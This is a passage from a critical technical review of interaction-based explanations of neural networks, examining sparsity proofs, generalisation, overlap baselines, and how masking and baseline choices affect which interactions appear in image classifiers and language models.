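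Ren and colleagues compared the full solution with real networks, including image classifiers, two small versions of BERT and a network for 3D objects, and found that the predicted and measured distributions matched well throughout the second phase. However, they took the final interactions from the trained network itself and chose the value of σ² at each epoch that gave the best match, which weakens the test. The theory therefore cannot predict which interactions a network will learn or how long it will take. It does predict the order in which interactions of different sizes grow, and the measurements could have contradicted that prediction.

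### Which interactions generalise

*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether large interactions hold for new data, which is a separate question from how late a network learns them. It calculated the average effect of each interaction over the training inputs of a category and again over the test inputs. The two sets of averages were usually more alike for small interactions than for large ones. Among networks of the same design, those that had overfitted more had stronger large interactions and learned the small ones more slowly.

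Zhou and colleagues also report that a network learning a large interaction tends to represent it at first as a mixture of smaller ones. For example, it might treat eyes and a nose as weak evidence of a face, and a nose and a mouth as further evidence, before it learns to require all three. They regard the initial mixture as a mistake that helps to explain why large interactions are hard to learn and generalise badly.

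In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured generalisation differently. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet into two equal halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each, one to study and the other as a reference. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the reference network, with an effect in the same direction. The reference network could only have learned the interaction from images that the first network was not trained on.

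By this measure, more than 70% of the total effect of single variables was generalisable, compared with 32.75% for sets of six. The share was 42.7% for interactions that raised the score and 31.6% for those that lowered it. These figures come from networks trained for 256 epochs. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was in sets of one or two variables. When Zhang and colleagues tracked another VGG-16 throughout training, they again found that medium and large interactions shrank at first and grew during overfitting.

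The contrast between 70% and 33% probably overstates the difference between single variables and sets of six. Each image has only ten single variables, and if most of them are salient in both networks, their effects will have the same direction half of the time by chance. There are 210 possible sets of six, so the same ones would seldom be salient in two unrelated networks. The effects of larger sets are also more sensitive to small differences between networks, for the arithmetical reason given earlier. A third is therefore a notable share of the effect at size six to find in both networks, and many large interactions do seem to reflect something in the data.

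The test also measures whether two networks agree, not whether what they learned is true. Two networks of the same design can learn the same misleading shortcut if it occurs in both halves of the dataset, as the blue birds on red backgrounds would have. An interaction that the second network didn't learn can also be a reliable guide to new images.

### Evidence that does not depend on masking

All of these results come from closely connected researchers who use the same measure. Other work has reached similar conclusions without it.

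Liu and colleagues use set size to explain three earlier findings, although the original experiments did not measure it. In 2017, Arpit and others trained networks on a mixture of real images and images of pure noise with arbitrary labels, and the networks learned to classify the real images first. In 2019, Mangalam and Prabhu found that networks first learn the examples that simpler methods, such as random forests, can also classify correctly. Xu and others found that networks learn smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. "Simple" may mean different things in these studies. For instance, a function of a single variable is simple in terms of set size, but if it varies rapidly, it is not simple in Xu's terms.

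Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, provide more direct evidence about size. They built artificial copies of a text dataset that preserved the relationships among tokens only up to a chosen number of tokens. Comparing a network's errors on these copies shows which relationships it has learned, without requiring baseline values. Transformers learned relationships among a few tokens first, and their errors on these levelled off while they continued to learn relationships among larger groups. This supports the claim that networks learn smaller relationships before larger ones, but not the claim that the larger ones are mostly overfitting.

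### Why parity is hard

Theoretical work on a much simpler problem, called sparse parity, suggests that size is only part of the difficulty. Suppose there are 100 switches, and a light is on when an odd number of five particular switches are on. The network is given random settings of all the switches and has to predict whether the light is on, without being told which five matter.

Learning which five switches control the light is hard because a network that has found four of them predicts no better than one that has found none. Someone who knows the positions of four switches still has only a 50% chance of predicting the light, because the fifth can always reverse the answer. Gradient descent makes little progress because almost no small change to the weights reduces the error until the network has found all five, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five switches out of 100.

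Networks can solve such problems, but slowly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that the number of training steps grows roughly like n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the number of switches and k is the number that matter. This is close to the theoretical limit for methods of this kind. Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises suddenly, although the weights move slowly towards the right switches throughout.

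An AND of five switches is much easier to learn than a parity of the same size. With an AND, the light is on only when all five switches are on, which is one setting out of 32. Among the settings where a given switch is on, the light is on in one out of 16. Each relevant switch therefore has an effect of its own, and a network can find the switches one at a time. This effect gets weaker as the set grows, since with ten switches the light is on in one setting out of 1,024 overall and one out of 512 when a given switch is on, but in a parity no single switch has any such effect. Concepts of the same size can therefore differ enormously in how hard they are to learn.

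### How a staircase helps

A large parity also becomes learnable if the output contains smaller terms that lead up to it. Write each switch as +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off. The product of several switches is then a parity, because each switch that is off reverses the sign. Consider the function

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

When the switches are set at random, the first switch on its own helps a network predict the output, but the second and third do not. Once the network has learned x₁, it can reduce the error further by learning x₁x₂, and then again by adding x₃. If the output had been x₁x₂x₃ alone, the network would have had to find all three switches at once.

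A learner that builds up to a five-way parity among 100 switches by trying one new switch at a time has to consider at most 100 candidates for the first step, 99 for the second and so on, or 490 in total. Without the smaller terms, it would have to consider all 75 million combinations of five switches.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) named this structure in *The staircase property* and proved that a certain kind of network can learn such functions efficiently. In 2022, Abbe and others showed that a more general version of the condition is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few variables from a modest amount of data. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) describes the same idea in terms of barriers. When a concept has several stages, the training error falls in steps, and each step is small enough for gradient descent to manage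 even when learning the whole concept at once would be too hard.

On this view, the small interactions that a network learns during the detour Zhou and colleagues observed may be steps that make the large interaction reachable, rather than mistakes. An AND provides such steps because each of its members, and each smaller group of them, is some evidence for the whole. The steady rise in difficulty with set size is therefore a reasonable rule for ANDs in ordinary data, but it should not hold for every function. A network could learn a five-way combination that has good intermediate steps long before it learns a three-way parity that lacks them.

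### Fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have recently applied the idea to large language models. Companies usually train such a model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the answers they want. Opinions differ on how much fine-tuning teaches the model. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, another paper from Quanshi Zhang's group, examined the question by sorting a model's interactions into those that fine-tuning removes, preserves or adds.

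The experiments covered seven combinations of model and dataset, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with between 3 and 8 billion weights. The datasets concerned emotions in text, legal reasoning and general instructions. The results had two stages, much like those for training from scratch:

- In a short first stage, usually within the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost a large number of interactions. Most of these involved many words. Their positive and negative effects almost cancelled out, and hardly any of them appeared in a second language model of a different design.
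- In a long second stage, the models gained many new interactions that were also large, cancelled each other and were specific to one model. The gap between training and test loss grew at the same time.

The preserved interactions were mostly small, and in most cases more than half of their effect also appeared in the second model. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise but soon starts to cause overfitting, and that developers could use interactions to decide when to stop.

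The evidence for stopping early is reasonable, because the growing loss gap does not depend on how one measures interactions. The evidence that fine-tuning teaches little is weaker, because developers had already tuned all the models to follow instructions or hold conversations, so the models may have had little of that kind left to learn. The result might be different for a model that has only been pretrained.

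The paper also tests whether the preserved interactions alone predict the next word better than the removed ones alone, and they do. This result mostly repeats the finding about cancellation, because the removed interactions cancel to almost zero and so could not have favoured any word strongly.

### Sensitivity to prompts

Language models sometimes change their answers when a prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as "Answers" becoming "ANSWERS". Qin and colleagues used interactions to study this in 50 open models. The work comes from Tongji University in Shanghai, not Zhang's group, though its senior author, Wen Shen, also worked on the 2023 paper about generalisation.

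They gave each model multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details like capital letters and separators. The variables were the words of the question and the options. For each salient interaction, they divided the change in its effect between two formats by the effect's average size. The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it disappears or reverses direction.

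Small interactions were the most stable and large ones the least. For example, in a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had an average instability score of 1.27, compared with 1.75 for the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3. Most salient interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same.

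Models became less sensitive with fine-tuning, more weights, worked examples in the prompt, and a design that uses all the weights for every word rather than a selection of them. A single worked example gave most of the benefit of adding examples. All four changes worked mainly by stabilizing the small interactions, which were already the most stable, and had little effect on the large ones. Qin and colleagues infer that models easily learn stable small interactions but have difficulty making large ones stable. They found the same pattern for open-ended questions and for more thoroughly reworded prompts.

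The finding about fine-tuning agrees with the other study, in which the interactions that survived were also small. But the problem with noise affects both studies. Changing the format slightly alters the score of every masked prompt, and the formula magnifies these changes most for large sets. Large interactions would therefore look sensitive to formatting even if the model handled them no differently. A useful control would be to add random errors of the same size to the scores from a single format and recalculate the interactions. If the gap between small and large sets were just as wide, it would be little evidence of what language models have learned.

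## Whether sparse and shared interactions are evidence of concepts

Random errors in the scores also matter when judging whether networks encode symbolic concepts. Quanshi Zhang's group infers that they do because a few interactions account for a network's scores and many of those interactions recur across inputs and networks. The argument depends on this sparsity and sharing, since universal matching holds for any table of numbers.

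In their 2024 paper on the two phases of training, Ren and colleagues themselves criticise methods that explain a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. A good match proves little, they argue, because the two can agree closely and still work in different ways. A list of AND and OR interactions is also a simpler model fitted to a network's outputs, but they think the objection doesn't apply to it because the interactions are few, recur across inputs and have consistent effects.

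A brief search found no independent critiques or reviews of this argument, so the calculations below are original to this report unless credited to a paper. Readers can check most of them with a pocket calculator.

### Pure noise and a purely linear model

Suppose a network's scores were pure noise, with an independent random number of variance s for each masked input. Each extra variable doubles the variance of an AND effect, so the effect of a set of k variables has variance 2ᵏ·s. The typical effect grows from 1.4 times the noise's standard deviation for one variable to 5.7 times for five and 32 times for ten. Li and Zhang count an effect as salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest. For ten variables, roughly 650 of the 1,023 effects would then be salient, whereas they found 20 to 80 in trained networks. Sparsity is therefore a real finding about these networks rather than a guaranteed result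 of the formula.

But a purely linear model is even sparser, as the bird classifiers suggested. One example is logistic regression, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results to get the log odds of an answer. With ten variables, it has at most ten effects and no interactions between variables.

Logistic regression would also do well on Li and Zhang's other three tests. A dictionary of ten entries would cover every salient effect in every input. Two models trained on the same data would end up with nearly the same weights, so they would share nearly all their effects. Variables typical of a category would usually push the score in the same direction. But logistic regression could not learn that "green hand" means a beginner, because it never combines two words.

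Li and Zhang would not count this as learning concepts. They measured the share of total effect strength that comes from interactions among several variables, which showed that their colour-based bird classifiers had become almost linear. Unlike the four main tests, this measure distinguishes a network that combines its inputs from one that only adds them up, but they reported it only for the bird classifiers.

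### The first sparsity proof

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that trained networks should be sparse. They set the score of the fully masked input to zero and look at the average score over all versions with exactly m variables visible. Their proof has three conditions:

1. No interaction among more than M variables has any effect, where M is smaller than n.
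2. The average score never falls as more variables become visible.
3. The average score does not collapse under masking. With m′ variables visible, it is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m visible, for some constant p. If p is 1, half the variables give at least half the score, and if p is 2, at least a quarter.

They illustrate the second condition with a small model of five variables, each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if masked:

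v = x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃.

Each term is an AND interaction with an effect of 1, so five of the 31 possible effects are non-zero. The average scores are as follows:

| Visible variables | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |

The paper gives 1.8 for three variables because of an error in one of the ten scores. The average never falls, and the third condition holds with p = 2.

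The proof uses the fact that these averages determine the total effect of all interactions of each size. Here the totals are 2 for single variables, 2 for pairs and 1 for the trio. If the averages meet the proof's conditions, the totals can't grow very fast as n increases.

To get from a total to a number of interactions, one also has to know how far positive and negative effects cancel. Let η be the size of the total divided by the sum of the absolute effects. It is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and close to 0 if they almost cancel. The absolute effects then add up to the total divided by η. Each salient effect contributes at least the threshold τ, so the number of salient effects of that size is at most

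|total| / (η·τ).

In the example η is 1, because no effect is negative. With a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 2 / (1 × 0.5) = 4 salient pairs out of ten, and the model has two.

In the paper on training phases, Ren and colleagues summarise the result as a bound that grows roughly with the square of n. Going from 10 variables to 20 would make the bound about four times as large, while the number of possible sets would grow by a factor of 1,024. The proof is appealing mainly because it suggests that sparsity should become more striking for longer inputs. This holds only if η does not shrink too quickly as n grows.

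Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, using ten words from each sentence. They left out sentences where the model had little confidence or predicted a word like "the". The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the rest, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. They then compared the average number of salient AND interactions with the bound, including a small network trained on data about television news:

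| Network | Salient interactions | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| Five-layer network | 54.4 | 229.1 |

Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, so the bound excludes most of them, though it is four to seven times higher than the actual number. The first condition contributed almost nothing to this comparison, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which with ten variables rules out only the interaction among all ten.

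### The second sparsity proof

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a proof that drops the condition about large interactions. Its two criteria again concern the average score at each number of visible variables. Monotonicity means that the average rises as more variables become visible. Smoothness means that it rises without sudden jumps, so each step differs from the one before by at most C/n for some constant C.

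The five-variable model meets both. If we rescale its full score to 1, the average rises in steps of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.36. The largest difference between neighbouring steps is 0.10, so C is 0.5.

The new bound covers AND and OR interactions of all sizes together:

number of salient interactions ≤ M / (η·ε).

The three quantities are:

- ε is both the threshold for a salient effect and the largest error allowed in matching any score. Zhang and colleagues set it to 2% of the average difference between the full and the fully masked score.
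- M, which has nothing to do with the M in the first proof, measures how much total effect the averages require. To find it, one adds up the effects of each size and type, takes the absolute values of these totals, and looks for the smallest sum that reproduces the averages to within ε.
- η again measures cancellation. It is the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

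In the rescaled example, M is 0.98, because the effects must add up to at least 1 − 0.02. There is no cancellation, so η is 1 and the bound is 0.98 / (1 × 0.02) = 49. The model has five of the 62 possible effects, so the bound is correct but very loose.

For real networks, Zhang and colleagues measured η instead of deriving it. It averaged 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image classifiers. If M is 1, these averages give bounds of about 133 and 202, but M can be much larger. For each combination of n, C and ε, they generated 10,000 random curves that met both criteria and calculated M for each. The largest 95th-percentile values of M they give for different input sizes are 7.8 and 108.5.

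An M of 7.8, with the average η for language models, gives a bound of about 1,040 salient effects. That would be a strong bound for 20 variables, which have about two million possible AND and OR effects. For ten variables, it would allow about half of the 2,048 possible effects to be salient. The networks in the experiments averaged between 10 and 79 salient effects, so the bound alone does not explain why they are so sparse.

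### How much depends on cancellation

Neither proof derives η from its conditions, and without a limit on η the conditions do not imply sparsity. For example, suppose a model has ten variables and its score is one tenth of the number visible, so the score rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Suppose also that the score of each partly masked input has a random error of about 0.05, with the errors adjusted to average zero among inputs with the same number of visible variables.

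The averages still rise in equal steps, so this function meets both 2026 criteria perfectly, as well as all three earlier conditions, with M = 9 and p = 1. Yet a typical effect among five variables is now about 0.28, or 14 times a threshold of 0.02, and more than 900 of the 1,023 AND effects are salient. Because η is about 0.004, the bounds still hold but no longer exclude anything.

Ren and colleagues recognise the problem and treat near-total cancellation as a separate case with a much weaker bound. The two papers therefore prove that a network has few salient interactions if its average scores are well behaved and its effects do not cancel too much. The result depends heavily on the second condition. Calculating η requires knowing every effect, and anyone who knows them all can count the salient ones directly. Ren and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their theory guarantees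 sparsity without any need to compute the interactions.

The measured values of η are still informative. According to Zhang and colleagues, η was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of the language models' inputs and 86.9% of the image classifiers', far above the 0.004 of the noisy example. These high values are partly due to the method, which chooses the AND-OR split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects, the denominator of η.

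The allowance for small errors also favours sparsity. In the first paper's experiments, the procedure could change each score by up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the full and the fully masked input. The effect of a five-variable set combines 32 scores, so the changes could alter it by up to 1.28 times that difference if they all shifted it in the same direction. This can't happen for every set at once, because the sets share scores, but a small allowance can still remove a large part of the effects of large sets. Ren and colleagues used the same allowance when they showed that large interactions in language models are close to zero, which is their main evidence for the first condition.

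### Smooth outputs without concepts

Even a network that meets every condition and has little cancellation may not use concepts. The conditions constrain only averages over all inputs with the same number of visible variables, so they don't show which variables work together. A network that responds to the phrase "green hand" could have the same averages as one that responds to "is" and "a" together.

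For example, suppose the score is the square of the fraction of variables that are visible. With ten variables, it is 0.25 when any five are visible and 1 when all ten are. This function rises smoothly and has p = 2. Each single variable has an effect of 0.01, each pair has an effect of 0.02, and every larger interaction has an effect of zero. None of the effects is negative, so η is 1. There are 55 salient interactions, almost the same number as in the network trained on television data. But the function only measures how much of the input is visible, so none of its 45 pair interactions represents a meaningful concept.

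A smooth function with diminishing returns can produce tiny effects without elaborate training, which also casts doubt on one of the group's arguments for treating small effects as zero. Ren and colleagues think it unrealistic that a network would be trained so elaborately that hundreds of scores almost cancelled and left a tiny effect. But suppose each visible variable closes 30% of the remaining gap to a maximum score of 1. The effects are then 0.3 for a single variable, −0.09 for a pair, 0.027 for a trio and about −0.008 for a set of four, shrinking by the same factor each time. Ren and colleagues report that the effects below their threshold fell off roughly exponentially, as they would for a smooth function like this, though other functions could produce the same pattern.

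Their explanation of sparsity fits this reading. They attribute it to tasks that require a network to give sensible answers when part of the input is missing, not to the network's design or internal features. This plausibly explains why a network's scores change gradually under masking, without involving concepts. The conditions also aren't necessary for sparsity, because the sentences that failed the second condition still had few salient interactions, averaging 43 to 80 compared with 29 to 51 for the others.

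Not every symbolic rule gives a sparse list of interactions, as the program for counting switches showed. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a sequence of ten binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, but p was between 9.9 and 19.7, so their bound no longer guaranteed sparsity. They exclude parity as untypical of classification because it involves no inference patterns, but it is still a symbolic rule. Another of their exceptions is a network that recognises the sky if any one of many patches is blue. They say this can count as a single concept, and one OR interaction does describe it, but adding OR interactions doesn't make the list for parity sparse.

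On the project's web page, Ren and colleagues call sparsity an important characteristic of symbolic representations, and they acknowledge that how to define a network's "primitives" is still an open problem. Even if every symbolic system were sparse, a sparse system might not be symbolic, so the inference from sparsity to concepts needs further evidence. The group's best candidate for that evidence is that interactions recur.

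### How much overlap chance produces

Ren and colleagues suggest that recurrence across inputs follows from sparsity, because a network that used different interactions for every input would need an enormous number of them. But the proof doesn't rule this out, and Li and Zhang found less recurrence when they trained networks on random labels. Recurrence therefore has to be measured against a fair comparison.

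Li and Zhang drew the random lists for their comparison of networks from all 2ⁿ sets of variables, most of which are medium-sized. This understates the overlap expected by chance if the sets found in real networks are mostly small. Ten variables, for example, form ten single-variable sets and 45 pairs. Two lists of 30 drawn at random from these 55 sets would share about 16 sets (30 × 30 / 55), or 55% of each list. Two lists of 30 drawn from all 1,023 non-empty sets would share about 3%.

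The reported overlaps for the two pairs of VGG networks were 61% and 56% when all salient interactions counted. This does not mean that those overlaps were due to chance, because the networks' salient interactions were not all so small and Li and Zhang's images had fewer possible sets. A fair baseline would use the actual number of interactions of each size. Here is an invented example in which each network has 30 salient interactions:

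| Set size | Possible sets | Salient in each network | Shared by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 45 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 210 | 4 | 0.1 |

The total is 10 out of 30, so the chance overlap is 33%. Nearly all of it comes from single variables and pairs.

Set size could also explain some of the increase in overlap among stronger interactions. In this example, a single variable chosen at random from the first network has an 80% chance of being salient in the second, compared with 27% for a random pair and 5% for a trio. If the strongest effects are mostly those of single variables, raising the threshold for the first network will increase the overlap even if the networks have no combinations in common. For the same reason, interactions among few variables would look more widely shared than those among many, a pattern that Chen and colleagues found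 in all three of their tasks.

The dictionaries have a similar weakness. A face with nine parts has nine single parts and 36 pairs. Counting AND and OR separately gives 90 small interactions, so a dictionary of 100 has room for all of them. Even if the network used a random set of small interactions for each face, the dictionary could still contain them all, and its coverage would depend mainly on what share of the salient interactions were small. The 83% coverage that Zhang and colleagues report for faces is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the interactions.

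Some of the evidence is harder to explain by chance. Zhang and colleagues counted an interaction as shared by two language models only if its effect had the same sign in both, which would halve the overlap expected by chance if signs were random. Chance would produce almost no overlap for larger sets of variables, so even a modest number of shared interactions among four or five variables would be strong evidence that two networks had learned something in common.

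### Controls that would settle more

Several controls could separate learned combinations from these other causes of overlap:

| Control | What it would test | What the group's papers report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random lists with matching set sizes | Whether overlap exceeds what small sets produce by chance | Random lists drawn from all sets |
| Untrained networks | Whether the overlap comes from training | Set sizes, but not overlap |
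| Shuffled labels | Whether the overlap depends on real patterns in the data | A partial version on one small dataset |
| A linear model of the same data | Whether the network shares more than single-variable effects | No comparison |

The shuffled labels come closest to a full control, but Li and Zhang tried them only with a five-layer network and did not measure the overlap in interactions between separately trained networks. A stronger test would be to train two networks on the same entirely random labels and compare their interactions. Training two networks on different random labels would also be useful, because any overlap in their interactions could not come from a shared task.

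Using untrained networks as a control requires some care because their interactions are mostly medium-sized. There are so many possible sets of that size that the overlap would be low by chance. A difference in overlap between trained and untrained networks might therefore reflect only a change in set size. Researchers would have to compare interactions of the same size.

A simpler control would be to randomly swap the names of the parts in one network's list of interactions, so that "nose" becomes "chin" throughout, and then recalculate the overlap with the other network's list. This keeps the number of interactions, their sizes and the way small sets fit inside larger ones, but breaks the match between the two networks' parts. Repeating the swap many times would show the range of overlaps to expect by chance, without running either network again.

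The control matters most for the method that Chen and colleagues designed to find shared interactions, which Zhang and colleagues also used to compare language models. That method explains two networks together and rewards matches between their interactions. It also assumes that both networks divide their scores between AND and OR interactions in a similar way, so it builds each network's division from a common part and a limited adjustment. The common part adds the same effects to both lists of interactions. The penalty on long lists limits this, but nobody knows how much agreement the method would find between two networks that had nothing in common. To find out, researchers would have to relabel one network's variables before running the search, because the search itself favours matches.

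## Whether the concepts depend on how inputs are chosen and masked

Swapping the names of parts would show how much two networks have in common, but only in the interactions that one procedure extracts. Researchers must choose what counts as an input variable, which variables to analyse, what to put in place of a masked one and which score to record. Studies that found sparse interactions made these choices differently. In the table, an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model.

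| Study | Input variables | Replacement for a masked variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Zhang, faces | nine parts marked by hand | average value |
| Li and Zhang, digits | parts marked by hand | zero |
| Zhang and colleagues, photographs | the ten most active of 25 blocks | a fixed vector in an early layer |
| Lou and colleagues, prompts | ten meaningful words chosen at random | a baseline embedding |
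| Qin and colleagues, quiz questions | every word of the question and options | a special mask token |

Sparsity therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of choosing and masking inputs, but the individual interactions might. Checking universal matching wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the matching holds for every one of these choices.

### What counts as one variable

If a researcher treats "green hand" as one variable, it has a single effect of 1.5, and the interaction of 1.2 between the two words disappears. Splitting a variable can add interactions. A nose that covers four patches has one effect if the whole nose is a variable, but up to 15 if each patch is a variable, one for each combination of patches.

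The 3D motorbikes are a real example. Their original annotations had six kinds of part: gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheel and frame. Li and Zhang split the wheels into front and back and the frame into three sections. The salient combination of light, front wheel and middle frame exists only because of this split. With the original parts, its effect would have been added to the effects of other combinations, such as light, back wheel and front frame.

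For text, Qin and colleagues use whole words as variables because language models split words into tokens differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. If tokens were the variables, Llama-2-7B could have an interaction between "Element" and "s" that Qwen3-8B could not have.

Set size also depends on the choice of input variables. The nose and mouth are two parts but many more pixels, so the claim that networks learn small sets first is always relative to that choice. When Li and Zhang used patches of similar pixels as variables instead of marked parts, the interactions were still sparse, but nobody can tell whether they were the same interactions, because they were between different variables.

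### Which variables to analyse

Exact calculation is practical for only about ten variables, so the rest of the input has to stay either masked or visible throughout, and this choice changes the effects. For example, keeping "a" visible adds the effect of all three words to the effect of "green" and "hand", which rises from 1.2 to 1.8.

The same rule applies to Li and Zhang's sentence about diabetes. The pair "body" and "stores" had an effect of 3.08 with the other variables masked. Adding "Diabetes" to the pair gave an interaction of −2.01, and adding "how" gave one of 1.95. The effect of the pair would therefore be 1.07 if "Diabetes" stayed visible and 5.03 if "how" did. All three effects are correct for their contexts, but a researcher who analyses only some of the words will report only one of them.

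Li and Zhang handle the background of photographs by fading it gradually from fully masked to fully visible and averaging the effects over these levels of masking. This average still depends on the background.

A related mismatch affects the 2026 sparsity proof. To count interactions in photographs, Zhang and colleagues masked ten blocks and left 15 visible. To check that image classifiers meet the proof's two criteria, they grouped all 25 blocks into 13 variables and masked those. So the evidence that the criteria hold and the evidence that interactions are sparse come from masking the same networks' inputs in different ways.

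### What replaces a masked variable

Suppose a network's score is x₁ times x₂, and the input is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The table compares two baselines:

| Unmasked variables | Score from baseline (0, 0) | Score from baseline (2, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 6 |
| **AND interaction** | **6** | **0** |

The network and the input are the same in both columns. In the second column, the baseline for x₁ equals its actual value, so masking x₁ changes nothing and the entire effect is attributed to x₂.

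If the baselines are b₁ and b₂, the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). With a baseline of (4, 0), it is −6. So when researchers use averages as baselines, the sign of the interaction depends on whether each value is above or below its average, even though the network always does the same multiplication.

A variable that equals its baseline can't take part in any interaction. In the handwritten digit images, the background is black, and black pixels have the value zero. A person might tell a 3 from an 8 by the gaps on the 3's left side, but with a baseline of zero, masking those gaps leaves the image unchanged.

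The baseline also affects how many variables each interaction contains. With a baseline of 0, the product of five variables, all equal to 1, is a single five-variable interaction. With a baseline of 0.5, it becomes 31 interactions of 1/32 each, 20 of which involve only two or three variables. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, prove that, for products of this kind, each wrong baseline can double the number of interactions.

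They define the right baseline as the one that gives the simplest explanation. One of their examples has a term of −4.52 times x₈, where x₈ is 0. They say that x₈ should get a Shapley value of zero, and count the 2.26 it gets from an average baseline of 0.5 as an error. But 2.26 correctly measures how much higher the score is than it would be with an average x₈. Every baseline sets up a comparison, and the network's weights don't determine which comparison a researcher should make.

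### Inputs unlike the training data

Networks learn from whole photographs and sentences. They still output a score for a face with eight of its nine parts greyed out, but training did little to make that score meaningful, because such inputs are outside the training distribution (the range of data the network learned from).

This problem is worst for the interactions that look most reliable. The AND effect of a pair among ten variables comes from four scores, each for an input with at least eight masked variables. OR effects are less affected, because the OR effect of a pair comes from inputs with at most two masked variables.

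Research on Shapley values faces the same difficulty, and Ren and colleagues summarise the usual remedies. Grey or black patches add edges and shapes that were not in the picture. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes. Replacing the masked values with values from other inputs ignores how variables depend on each other and could put one person's eye in another's face. Using only values that fit the visible part looks more natural but keeps some of the masked information, because a visible right eye is a good guide to what the masked left eye looked like.

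Ren and colleagues tested these methods by masking random parts of 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. They measured the total strength of the interactions that remained, subtracted the strength found in pure noise, and divided the result by the strength in the original image. A lower ratio is better, though even perfect masking would leave the interactions among the visible parts.

| Replacement | Digits | Photographs |
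| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that fit the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was the worst baseline for digits, and the average was the worst for photographs. Li and Zhang, from the same research group, later used these same baselines for digits and photographs when they tested whether networks encode concepts. Their photographs came from other datasets, so the ranking might have been different for those.

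One reply, from *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), is that objects are often partly hidden in practice, so a well-trained network learns to classify them from what remains visible. This is plausible for a motorbike behind a parked car, but less so for a motorbike whose parts have all been moved to a single point, which is how the group masks 3D objects.

For text, Qin and colleagues say that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural input. That is reasonable for BERT, which was trained on text containing such tokens, but a sentence full of them is probably unlike the training data of most of the models they tested.

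Leaving much of the input visible also helps. Zhang and colleagues' most heavily masked photograph still shows over half of the picture. But all the effects then depend on the part left visible.

### Learned baselines

Ren and colleagues proposed learning the baseline values from the network. The ideal values would leave the fewest salient interactions, but searching for them takes too long. Their method instead looks for values that weaken interactions among small sets of inputs, on the theory that wrong baselines break large interactions into many small ones.

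In tests on 100 artificial formulas whose correct baselines were known to be 0 or 1, the method found the correct one about 98% of the time. On real data, searches that started from zero and from the average usually ended at similar values. There were exceptions, illustrated by a formula in which 0.5 and −0.5 are equally good baselines for the same variable, so the simplest explanation is not always unique.

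Learned baselines are better than arbitrary ones, but they make sparsity weaker evidence that networks encode symbolic concepts. If a researcher chooses the baseline to reduce the number of interactions, then splits the output between AND and OR to reduce it further, the sparsity is partly a result of the search. The method also disfavors interactions among small sets of input variables, which other papers from the group describe as the ones that networks learn first and share most. Comparing set sizes under learned and ordinary baselines would show how much those findings depend on the baseline.

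### Which layer to mask

For photographs, Zhang and colleagues mask activations after a few layers, which avoids putting grey rectangles in the picture. The later layers still receive an unusual mixture of ordinary activations and a fixed vector. Activations at the edge of a visible block also contain some information from the masked block beside it.

The layer at which a researcher masks the inputs can change which interactions appear. Suppose the early layers of a language model combine "green" and "hand" and store the result in the vector for "hand". If the researcher masks the words at the input, they have a strong interaction. After the layers have combined them, masking the vector for "hand" removes the whole phrase and masking the vector for "green" removes almost nothing, so the phrase's effect is attributed to "hand" alone, even though the network still uses the phrase.

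### Which score to use

Suppose each of two words adds 2 to the log odds of an answer, and the log odds are 0 when both are masked. The four log odds are then 0, 2, 2 and 4, so there is no interaction. As probabilities, these are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which gives an interaction of −0.28. If the log odds were −4 when both words are masked, the interaction between the probabilities would be +0.28.

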